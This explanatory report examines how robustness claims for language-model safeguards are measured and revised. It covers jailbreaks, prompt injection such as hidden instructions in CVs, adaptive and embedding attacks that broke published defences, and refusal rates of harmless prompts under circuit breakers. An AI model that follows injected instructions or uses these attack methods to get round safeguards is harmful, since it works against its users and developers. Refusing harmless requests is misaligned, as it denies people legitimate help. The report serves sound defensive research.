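# How published robustness claims for safety-tuned language models are tested and revised

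## What does a robustness claim say, and what counts as revising it?

A robustness claim is a published statement that a language model, or a safeguard built around one, resists attempts to make it misbehave. AI companies make such claims when they release models, and academic researchers make them when they propose new protections. The claim usually comes with a number, such as "attacks succeeded on 2% of test requests". Outside testers then try the same system and often get a different number. Whether the new number contradicts the old one depends on what each test measured.

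### Safety tuning, defences and attacks

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing, but this alone does not reliably make it decline harmful requests. Developers therefore train it further, and the result is called a safety-tuned model. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes how the resulting models appear helpful, harmless and honest in many standard interactions but still fail in targeted tests.

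The extra training is one defence among several. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, sort defences by where they act:

- an input filter screens the user's message before the model receives it;
- a system prompt, the standing text that a developer places ahead of every conversation, carries safety instructions;
- fine-tuning changes the model's own parameters;
- an intervention during generation steers or stops an answer while the model is producing it;
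- an output filter checks the finished answer.

The filters are often safeguard classifiers, separate models used only to detect harmful text. Every defence has drawbacks. Developers must repeat fine-tuning for each new model, and filters add computation to each query. A defence can also block harmless questions, and a system that refused everything would have a perfect robustness score. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of combined defences, therefore reports usefulness on ordinary requests alongside attack results.

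A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a bookshop might run an assistant that must never give away the ending of a detective novel. The assistant refuses when a customer asks for the murderer's name, but when the customer then asks for a letter of condolence to the murderer's family, it writes one with the name at the top. In Xu and colleagues' formal definition, the attacker transforms a forbidden request into a different prompt, and a judge compares the model's response with the original request. In the bookshop example, the judge checks only whether the letter reveals the murderer's name.

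An attacker can carry out a prompt injection without talking to the model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so. This works because language models predict the next piece of text from everything before it, with no built-in boundary between the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's data. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, reports that researchers found hidden instructions in at least 1% of 200,000 real CVs, though for ethical reasons they did not test whether the instructions worked.

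A user who jailbreaks a model works against its designer, whereas a prompt injector works against the user. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, accordingly classifies jailbreaking as a direct prompting attack and puts indirect prompt injection in a separate class. A low success rate for jailbreaking is not evidence that a model resists prompt injection, or vice versa.

### The parts of a claim

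Suppose the bookshop publishes tests of version 2.1 in which customers tried to learn the endings of 100 novels. They could send ten messages per novel and saw only the assistant's written replies. A staff member read every reply and judged that the customers had obtained four endings. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which an attack gets the forbidden result, is 4%. Each of these details affects the ASR.

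The system version includes the model's name, any filters, the system prompt and the setting that controls how random the model's answers are. Changing any of these makes a different system, which may have a different ASR.

A robustness claim needs to define the forbidden behaviours, and the test requests need to match that definition. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts based on AI companies' usage policies. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten prompts about political activities. Seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A high attack success rate (ASR) on such prompts is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

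Attackers also differ in their goals. One may want a single forbidden answer, while another may want a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. A universal jailbreak is normally harder to find, so a developer can truthfully report that testers found none even if the system still occasionally gives forbidden answers.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which broke twelve published defences, distinguishes three levels of attacker access. With the full weights, an attacker can inspect the model's internal numbers and calculate which changes to a prompt push it towards a forbidden answer. With output scores, the attacker can only send queries, but sees the probability the model gave each possible next word. With text only, the attacker sees what an ordinary user sees. A system that withstands attackers with full access also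 withstands those with less, but the reverse does not follow.

The attack budget is the number of queries, the computing power or the human hours an attacker may use. It can greatly affect the measured success rate, because most models vary in how they answer the same question. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, that chance rises from 1% with one attempt to about 60% with 90. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to the older open model Llama 2, without any jailbreak, 100 times each. Their stricter judge had counted no successes with one attempt per request, but counted a success on half of the requests with 100 attempts.

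Researchers disagree about how large a budget to assume an attacker has. Nasr and colleagues assume ample computing power, because they are testing whether a defence works at all and do not count a few days of processor time as real protection. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much money an attacker should expect to spend before finding a universal jailbreak. This estimate seems more useful to a company that wants to deter casual misuse, but it is less reassuring where the attacker is rich or the harm is very large.

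The judge is the person or model that decides whether an output counts as a success. One attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 96.0% under a judge that looked only for the absence of refusal phrases, and 2.7% under one that also graded how specific and convincing the answers were. On one model, 31 of the 50 selected responses only translated the request back into English. The gap between judges is usually smaller, but it can still matter. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight judges over identical outputs from a single attack and got ASRs between 1.9% and 7.7%. Of the 76 papers they reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

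Even with all of this fixed, authors can compute the ASR in several ways. They can average over all attempts, or count a request as broken if any of N attempts succeeds; *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* treats these as separate metrics. A stricter rule requires the success to repeat. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of randomness in jailbreak tests, shows that the ASR can drop sharply under this rule because lucky successes no longer count. Chouldechova and colleagues trace the gap in one published comparison, 89% for a new attack against 31% for an older one, to a difference in how the rates were computed. The new attack had 392 responses per request to pick from and the older one had only one, so the figures do not show which attack is better.

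In security research, a threat model states the assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat it as part of the defence itself. They argue that without one, a claim is either impossible or trivially easy to falsify. They also hold that the threat model should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, as is standard in cryptography, although the defender may keep a small secret that is easy to replace, like a key.

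### Why testing is one-sided

A developer who says that a system resists attack within a threat model is making a claim about every attack the threat model allows, including those nobody has thought of. The relevant measure is the worst-case ASR, the highest rate that any of these attacks can achieve. Testers can try only some of them, so the highest ASR they find is a lower bound on the worst case, which could be as high as 100%.

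*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) examines image classifiers, which attackers fool with changes too small for people to notice. It calls the gap between a model's true risk and its measured risk the model's "obscurity" to the attack used. The paper argues that a good score can mean either that the defence leaves few failures for any attack to find or that the attack was too weak to find them, and that the score alone does not show which.

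The invented results below are for one defence and ten forbidden requests. Under the threat model, the attacker has text-only access and can send up to 1,000 messages per request, which is enough to run all three attacks.

| Attack | Requests on which it succeeds | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of old jailbreaks | 3 | 10% |
| Off-the-shelf automated search | 3, 7, 8 | 30% |
| Attack designed against this defence | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 9 | 60% |
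| Best of the three for each request | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 80% |
| Every attack the threat model allows | unknown | at least 80% |

A developer who stopped after the first row would publish 10%, which is accurate for that test but far too low as an estimate of the worst case. The fourth row is higher than the third because a real attacker can switch methods between requests. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting results case by case like this. No attack has succeeded so far on requests 4 and 10, which could mean that the defence protects them or that a fourth attack, not yet tried, would succeed.

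The first row is a static test, which uses a fixed set of attacks written before the defence existed. The third is an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an influential study of broken image defences, defines this as an attack constructed after the defence is completely specified, by someone who uses knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model. CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, ran both kinds of test on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The upgraded model resisted previously tested hijacking attacks, a form of prompt injection against AI agents, much better than its predecessor, but the measured ASR rose dramatically when staff tried new attacks developed for the upgraded model.

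The lower bound depends on the judge's accuracy. If the true success rate is α, and the judge recognises a share T of real successes and wrongly counts a share F of failures as successes, the measured ASR will average Tα + F(1 − α). Against a perfect defence, α is zero and the measured ASR averages F, so a judge that miscounts 5% of failures will produce an ASR of about 5% even though no attack succeeded. Testers can remove this error by checking each apparent success by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did.

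The evidence needed to refute a robustness claim also depends on how strong the claim is. One verified successful attack refutes "no attack works", but refuting "at most 5% of requests are vulnerable" requires showing a rate above 5% on comparable requests. Much outside testing is meant only to produce what Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof", an example showing that a failure is possible.

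### Four outcomes of outside testing

A robustness claim is refuted when an attack within its own threat model pushes robustness below the published figure. Uesato and colleagues refuted claims for several image defences this way. One defence had kept 75% of attacked pictures correctly labelled under the kind of attack its designers had used. A stronger attack, with no larger changes to the pictures, brought that below 10%. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a defence claimed 99% accuracy and later work cut it to 80%, later papers should cite 80%, because the original result is wrong. Refutations vary in size, however, and few users would need to act on a one-point drop, even though it technically refutes the claim. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) re-tested 49 image models from recent defence papers. All but one scored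 below the published figure, but the drop exceeded 10% for only 13 of them.

A claim is narrowed when the system fails under a wider threat model than the one the claim states. Suppose someone obtains the full weights of the system in the table and breaks all ten requests. The worst-case ASR for attackers with full access is then 100%. For text-only attackers, the evidence still supports "at least 80%", because they cannot use an attack that needs the weights. Carlini and colleagues call such findings important and useful, since they may show that a defence has limited value in practice, but do not count them as a break.

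This rule could protect weak work, because an author can choose a threat model so mild that nothing refutes the claim. Critics can then challenge the threat model itself. Carlini and colleagues, for instance, see no justification for assuming an attacker who is unaware of the defence. The rule also protects only the claims that authors actually limited. If the announcement calls a model "secure" and the text-only condition appears in an appendix, a successful full-access attack refutes the announcement but not the reported figure. If authors state no threat model, nobody can say whether a successful outside attack refutes the claim or narrows it. When a result lacks its target model, judge, access assumptions or attempt budget, Ulurmak and Kurban keep only a narrower claim in words in their survey.

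A robustness claim becomes obsolete when the developer repairs or replaces the system, because the old figure and any refutation of it describe a version people no longer use. Blocking the reported attack does not restore the original claim, since the prompts from that attack are only a static test of the new version. Under the definition in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, an adaptive attack on a modified defence must account for the modification, so the repaired system needs a new evaluation.

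A robustness claim is upheld when capable testers attack within the threat model and fail to change the reported figure much. Uesato and colleagues found this for adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images. Its accuracy stayed close to 47% under attacks that defeated other defences. Some rival defences had started at 75%, but the 47% figure was far more trustworthy. How much such a result counts depends on who attacked, with what access and for how long, and it holds only until someone finds a better attack.

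## How often do published claims fail when outsiders test them?

When outsiders re-test several published defences together, they usually break most of them. Four well-known studies weakened 7 of 9, 13 of 13, 8 of 8 and 12 of 12 defences. The pooled figure of 95% is not a reliable failure rate, because the testers chose which defences to attack, some of the breaks were only partial, and researchers seldom write up a defence that holds.

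### Image classifiers, 2018 and 2020

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. They excluded two that came with mathematical proofs and one that claimed only to resist attackers without access to the model. The study reports on all nine that remained, each of which claimed to withstand an attacker with full access, so it is closer to a census than any of its successors.

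Seven of the nine defences disrupted gradients, the calculations that show an attacker which small changes to a picture push the classifier towards a mistake. Standard attacks follow gradients, so they failed even though the classifiers could still be fooled. With attacks designed to get round this, Athalye and his co-authors cut accuracy on attacked pictures to between 0% and 9% for six defences used on their own. (One of the six was a detection method whose inventors said they had not intended it as a defence.) The seventh, Defense-GAN, still classified 55% of attacked pictures correctly, so it counts as a partial break. The other two used adversarial training and their claims stood, though one had claimed only about 16% accuracy under attack.

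Each of these attacks stayed within the threat model defined in the paper it targeted, so it refuted the paper's claim rather than just narrowing it.

In response, more researchers began testing their own image defences with adaptive attacks. The share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To see whether the newer claims were sounder, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from three leading conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, even though the inventors of almost all of them had already tried adaptive attacks.

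They chose defences that each illustrated a different idea, rather than testing every one, and where two seemed likely to fail in the same way they kept only one. However, they report results for every defence on their initial list, so they did not drop any that proved hard to break. They had expected one of the thirteen to survive, because its inventors "seemed to have done everything right". It did better than most, but one version's accuracy under attack fell from 55% to 37%, and another's from 30% to 11%. Most of the other defences ended up no more robust than an undefended model.

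Tramèr and colleagues contacted the teams behind all thirteen defences before publishing. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked and one did not reply, so it is unlikely that many of the reported breaks were the testers' errors.

How often claims fail also depends on how large a drop counts as failure. In the 2020 re-test of 49 image models described earlier, the count of failures is far lower if small drops are ignored.

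### Eight defences against prompt injection

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of test to eight defences for AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a bank account. Three were detectors that flag suspicious text. Four changed what the model reads, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text or by paraphrasing that text. The last trained the model on examples of failed attacks.

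On an agent built from Vicuna-7B, a small open model, ordinary injections succeeded in 56% of 100 test cases without a defence and 12% after the extra training. The testers then optimised a string of text against each defence separately, which raised the attack success rate above 50% for every defence. The same happened on a Llama 3 agent, even though ordinary injections had succeeded against it only 9% of the time without any defence. One widely available detector flagged 61% of the ordinary injections, but only 1% of the optimised ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama 3 agent.

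The attacker in this study had full access to the agent, the detectors and the prompts, which an outsider attacking a commercial product would rarely have. Most of the eight defences were general techniques that Zhan and colleagues implemented themselves, so there was often no specific published figure to refute. They did not test combinations of defences, which might have been harder to beat.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

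Nasr and colleagues came closer to testing published claims. They picked twelve recent defences to cover a wide range of techniques: special prompts, extra training, filters, and checks that rely on information hidden from the attacker. Against each one they used whichever of their attacks seemed most likely to work. The attacks came from four families:

- Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to decide which words to change. The team considers them unreliable on language models and used them against only one defence.
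- Reinforcement-learning attacks train a second language model to write the attacks. It proposes some text, gets a score for how close the text came to succeeding, and learns from the scores. It had five tries per session and 32 sessions per test case.
- Search attacks keep a pool of earlier attempts and ask a language model to improve on the promising ones, with up to 800 queries per case.
- Human attackers competed online for $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part, across 40 challenges, and could watch what the agent did after each attempt.

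Most of the prompt-injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out simulated office tasks while reading text that may contain planted instructions. The table shows results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without various defences, except for StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Data Sentinel, which used other models. For those three, the "before" column gives the result their inventors reported. For the rest, it gives the ASR of AgentDojo's standard fixed attack.

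| Type of defence | Defence | Before | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 30% | 100% |
| Special prompt | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| Special prompt | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| Extra training | StruQ | near 0% | 100% |
| Extra training | MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| Filter | Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
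| Filter | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 0% | 89% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | near 0% of attacks missed | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

The other two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the reinforcement-learning attack had a success rate of 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers.

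PIGuard resisted attacks best, but with it Gemini completed only 39% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, down from 74% without it. It is unclear how much resistance PIGuard would retain if tuned to interfere less.

MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent attempts the same action both times, MELON treats the action as the result of planted text. On the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON works, and 95% when the attacker did. The higher figure seems more relevant for a published method, since anyone can read the paper.

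The choice of underlying model made a large difference. Nasr and colleagues ran seven of the defences on four models each, and the adaptive attack success rate was 90% or more in 14 of the 28 combinations. On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the rate ranged from 47% with Spotlighting to 81% with the Protect AI Detector, compared with 75% with no defence. The team believes a larger budget would break these combinations too, which is plausible but untested. The 47% might reflect real protection from Spotlighting, or it might be chance, because the search ran only once per case and its results vary a lot between runs.

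Some of these results also come from different tests than the original ones. Spotlighting came out before AgentDojo, so its 99% result shows that the technique fails in a newer setting, not that its inventors misreported their own experiment. The evidence against MetaSecAlign is more direct because its 2% and 96% results both come from AgentDojo.

### What "humans 100%, search 69%" means

Nasr and colleagues report that people succeeded in 100% of the 29 scenarios that both they and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. A scenario counted as a human success if any participant solved it. Up to about 500 people might try a given scenario, whereas the search had one run of up to 800 queries. Pooling people raises the success rate just as repeated attempts do. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of solving a scenario, at least one of them almost certainly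 would.

The best individual who attempted all 29 scenarios solved 75% of them, slightly more than the search did. The search beat the only two other people who attempted all 29. A large crowd clearly found attacks that one run of the search missed, but there is little evidence that a skilled person beats the search. The pooled figure is still the relevant one for a public product, because any user can attack it and a single successful attack can spread.

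The results differ again when measured by success rate per submission. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 0.4% of submissions succeeded with MELON and 11.1% without it, so MELON looks useful by this measure. But in the PromptGuard challenge, several models had a higher rate of successful submissions with the filter than without it. These rates are poor measures of a defence because contestants varied in skill and effort, and many submitted repeatedly.

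### Filters and unfamiliar prompts

Outsiders can also find a gap by running a defence on new prompts, without attacking it adaptively. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten publicly available safeguard classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B performed best overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

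These drops are not like for like. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a classifier that lets nearly everything through would score far better on the public set. Young also gives each classifier's overall accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts, which makes it possible to estimate the gap on harmful prompts alone:

| Classifier | Reported accuracy, public → new | Estimated share of harmful prompts caught, public → new |
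|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | about 90% → about 30% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | about 22% → about 20% |

Qwen3Guard's drop is therefore real on this test set, but the drop almost disappears for Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B, which was missing most harmful prompts from the start.

The cause is uncertain even for Qwen3Guard. Its developers may have trained it on the public prompts, or the new prompts may be harder. Young wrote the new prompts in styles expected to succeed, and some look borderline. For example, one labelled as an attack is a question about what protects against social engineering. With only 145 prompts, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. The study is good evidence that a score on public prompts can mislead, but it does not reliably estimate by how much.

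### Re-tests from 2026

Several groups have since automated adaptive testing, usually with much weaker attackers than Nasr and colleagues assumed. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models. Its attacker does not know which defence is running and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. A language model uses that feedback to rewrite the injection a few times. On OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, five of the ten defences had kept the success rate of static attacks close to zero, but the adaptive attack succeeded against four of those five.

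The exception was Progent, which checks each action the agent tries to take against a set of permissions rather than trying to recognise malicious text. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested it separately in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Progent cut the average ASR from 25.8% to 4.2% under standard attacks, and an attack designed specifically for it reached only 2.6%. Outsiders rarely write up a defence that survives their tests. This test was small, with a single attack template and one fairly weak open model, and the team says that a stronger optimised attack remains to be tried. Still, two teams using different attacks have failed to break Progent, which is not true of most defences in this literature.

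Another defence survived in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), which used an automated attacker to test nine configurations meant to stop a model leaking secrets. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. An ordinary software filter, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. That is encouraging, but the attacks all came from one system, so they are not 15,000 independent tests. The task may also be unusually easy to defend, because a developer knows which secrets to look for.

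Two more studies from 2026 report smaller failures than the 2025 studies did. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest static and the strongest adaptive attack on each of several defences. Under the adaptive attacks, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on the small open model Qwen3-4B, and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B. The paper proposes a competing defence, which gave the researchers an interest in seeing the older ones fail, but their figures are still lower than those of Nasr and colleagues. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), an existing automated attack broke 2 of 80 scenarios, and the researchers' own attack broke 6 with a budget of 25 queries. They also varied the model that writes the attacks, up to Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and found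 that a defender's measured resistance depends on that model's capability.

### Why the success rates are not comparable

PIGuard appears in three of these studies, with a different result each time:

| Study | Model protected | What the attacker could see | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | the agent's output and PIGuard's confidence score | 71% |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | only whether an attempt succeeded | 28.0% |
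| *Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* | small open models | the outcome of each attempt | up to 50.0%, for a group including PIGuard |

All three figures may be correct, since they measure different systems under different attackers, and none of them is PIGuard's "true" ASR. For the same reason, Nasr and colleagues' results don't show that PIGuard, at 71%, is safer than, say, Data Sentinel, which faced a different attack on a different task. Nasr and colleagues warn against such comparisons.

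The studies' results also cannot simply be added up, because some of the studies tested the same defences. Zhan et al. and Nasr et al. both attacked the Protect AI detector and the technique of repeating the user's request. StruQ failed against Nasr et al. and in an earlier re-test by Jia et al. that Narisetty et al. describe. Repeated breaks make it more certain that a particular defence is weak, but they add little evidence about how many other defences are weak.

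### How selection affects the count

Suppose that a share f of all published defences would fail a competent outside test. Outsiders test and write up a share a of the defences that would fail, and a share b of those that would hold. The failure rate in the published record is then

fa / (fa + (1 − f)b).

The failure rate in the published record is accurate if outsiders are equally likely to report on defences that fail and defences that hold. If half of all defences would fail, and outsiders report on 40% of those but only 4% of the rest, the failure rate in the published record will be 91%.

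There are good reasons to think that a is larger than b. A tester with limited time will prefer a defence that looks breakable, and a failed attack is hard to publish because it may only mean that the attacker was not good enough. Nasr and colleagues say they skipped defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They argue that such defences suit only a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness. That may be right in general, but Narisetty and colleagues cite a fairly small loss of usefulness for CaMeL, which solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack compared with 84% for an undefended system. The "twelve out of twelve" result therefore covers the kinds of defence that seemed open to attack and leaves out a kind that may be stronger.

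Selection probably does not explain all the failures. The 2018 ICLR study left little room for selection and still found that seven of nine claims failed. But if the three defences it excluded would all have held, the failure rate for the conference would be seven of twelve, or 58%. Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they had picked, including one they expected to hold.

The failure rate also depends on the testers' skill. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote three of the four studies counted at the start, and Florian Tramèr co-wrote two. They are among the most experienced attackers in the field, so a typical outside team might break fewer defences. The studies by Zhan and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues suggest that other teams can still break many.

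### What sample would give a true failure rate

A trustworthy failure rate would need a defined population, such as every language-model defence published at the main machine-learning and security conferences in a given year with a stated threat model and a measured attack success rate. Testers would need to test all of them or a random sample, including defences that look hard to attack. They would also need to report separately on any they could not test because the code was missing, since leaving these out would bias the sample towards authors who share their work.

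The testers would also need to decide in advance what counts as a failure. They might reasonably say a defence has failed if a verified attack within its own threat model raises the ASR more than ten percentage points above the published figure. They should give each defence a similar amount of expert time and computing power, and publish every result, including failed attacks.

The sample would have to be larger than any so far. If twelve defences drawn at random all failed, the true failure rate could still be as low as about 74% at the 95% confidence level. Estimating the rate to within ten percentage points would require about 35 defences if the true rate is near 90%, and nearly 100 if it is near 50%. This would be a lot of work because each defence needs its own attack, but automated attackers like the one in Ma and colleagues' benchmark could test the defences first, leaving human experts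 to attack only those that survive. Like any measured ASR, the result would still be a lower bound.

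## What happened to the claims for circuit breakers and tamper-resistant safeguards?

Two claims from the summer of 2024 have enough history to show what happens to a claim once someone disputes it. "Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" claimed that its training method protects a model against attacks it has never seen. "Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" claimed that its protection survives even when attackers download the model and retrain it. By the end of the year, outside testers had badly weakened both claims, though some parts of each held up.

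### How circuit breakers work

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argued that a model trained this way will still produce harmful text once a jailbreak gets past the refusal. They tried to disrupt the harmful answer itself, whatever the prompt.

Each layer of a language model turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, called representations. Zou and colleagues changed a model's representations of harmful text while keeping those of harmless text the same. To do this, they collected one set of harmful answers and another of ordinary conversations and appropriate refusals. For models that already refused well, they removed the users' requests from the harmful set, because these models would otherwise refuse before reaching the harmful part.

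If r is the original model's representation of some text and r′ is the new model's, the training tries to minimise two quantities:

- for harmful text, max(0, cos(r, r′)), where the cosine is 1 when r and r′ point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles;
- for harmless text, ‖r − r′‖, the distance between the two.

Training starts with all the weight on the first quantity and ends with equal weight on both. If the training works, the model cannot continue a harmful answer even after it has begun one.

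Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers on two small open models with HarmBench requests. The average attack success rate across nine attacks and one test without an attack fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B. Scores on standard capability tests fell by less than 1%. They also presented Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combines circuit breakers with related techniques. Its attack success rate was 0% for eight of the nine attacks and 7.9% for the other.

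"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" claims protection even against "powerful unseen attacks" in its abstract, but its conclusion limits the claim to single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends only one message. Several of the nine attacks tested adapt to the model they target, but none was designed specifically to get around circuit breakers.

### The cost in refused questions

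Soon after the company Gray Swan AI released the trained models, outside researchers measured how often circuit breakers make Llama 3 refuse harmless prompts. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts meant to look harmful, the refusal rate rose from 4% to 38.5%. Zou and colleagues had reported a much smaller rise, from 2.2% to 6.2%, on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. When a reader asked about the difference, the researchers ran five models on both sets:

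| Model | Refusals on OR-Bench | Refusals on WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 4% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3 with circuit breakers | 38.5% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5% | 18.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9% | 20% |

The WildChat result was close to the original one. In a sample of only 200 prompts, circuit breakers raised the number of refusals from 11 to 18. But the researchers read these refusals and found that most had little to do with harm. Claude, for example, often declined to write stories about copyrighted characters. The model with circuit breakers stood out on OR-Bench, which has far more prompts near the line between harmless and harmful. In another test, the model refused to respond to someone who only mentioned that a neighbour dealt drugs and liked guns.

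Another reader thought it reasonable to refuse prompts as suspicious as some of those in OR-Bench. The researchers replied that developers can decide how suspicious a prompt must be before a model refuses it, but that a stricter threshold also lowers the attack success rate. Part of the measured improvement could therefore come from a stricter threshold.

A fair comparison would hold the refusal rate fixed, as Zou and colleagues did in one experiment comparing circuit breakers with simple detectors that read the model's representations and stop harmful answers. When both methods refused 6.2% of WildChat prompts, attacks on Llama 3 succeeded on average 3.1% of the time with circuit breakers and 6.8% with the better detector. That is some evidence of a real gain, but WildChat probably has too few borderline prompts for the result to be conclusive. The claim that circuit breakers barely reduce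 a model's usefulness holds for everyday conversation but needs qualifying for prompts that mention dangerous things.

The outside researchers also questioned the robustness results. Many automated attacks search for a prompt that makes the model open its answer with a fixed phrase of agreement. The researchers tried different openings on one harmful request, and the fourth worked. A critic objected that they had tuned the attack on the only request they reported, and that a defence which quadruples an attacker's work is still valuable. The researchers answered that even one success counts against a worst-case claim. But Zou and colleagues had reported an attack success rate of 2.5% for this type of attack on Llama 3, which is compatible with a single success.

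### A better attack and a looser count

Stronger evidence came in July 2024 from *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024), which repeated the only attack that had made any progress against Cygnet. The attack targets embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model converts text into before processing it. Someone who has the model's weights can skip the text and feed in any numbers, including ones that correspond to no word, which gives them much more freedom than writing a prompt does.

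Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to the original attack. First, they replaced the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the numbers, because the original one was very sensitive to its step size. Second, they started from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of identical filler characters, which had tended to make the model produce more filler after the forced opening. Third, they generated 20 outputs per request while the attack was running and counted the request as broken if any of them was harmful.

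| Attack and counting rule | ASR on Mistral 7B | ASR on Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Better optimiser and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, counting any of 20 outputs | 100% | 100% |

The second row is the fair comparison with the first. The better attack added about 42 percentage points on each model, with no extra computation. The looser count added another 43 and 48 points. Schwinn and Geisler did not report how the original attack would have done with 20 outputs, so it is unknown how much the looser count alone would have raised the original figures.

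The looser count is reasonable for this threat model, since an attacker who has the weights can generate 20 answers and keep the best, but it also gives the judge 20 chances to make a mistake. Against a perfect defence, a judge that mistakes 1% of failures for successes would, on average, record a success on 18% of requests. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 random successes by hand and found one error, but other outputs had broken that request anyway. Among 20 outputs judged to be failures, they found three real successes. Judge error therefore probably does not explain the 100% success rate.

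The same attack also reached a 100% success rate on three models without circuit breakers, so its results cannot show whether circuit breakers help. The middle row suggests that they might, because even the weaker original attack had succeeded 92.1% and 80.4% of the time on the undefended versions of the two models.

These results refute the published figures for embedding attacks but provide little evidence about attackers who can only send text. Zou and colleagues had called the embedding attack unrealistically strong. Schwinn and Geisler agree for closed models, where users cannot access the embeddings, but recommend the attack as a sanity check. An attack with this much freedom should nearly always succeed, so a low success rate suggests that something is wrong with the test.

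### Human attackers with several messages

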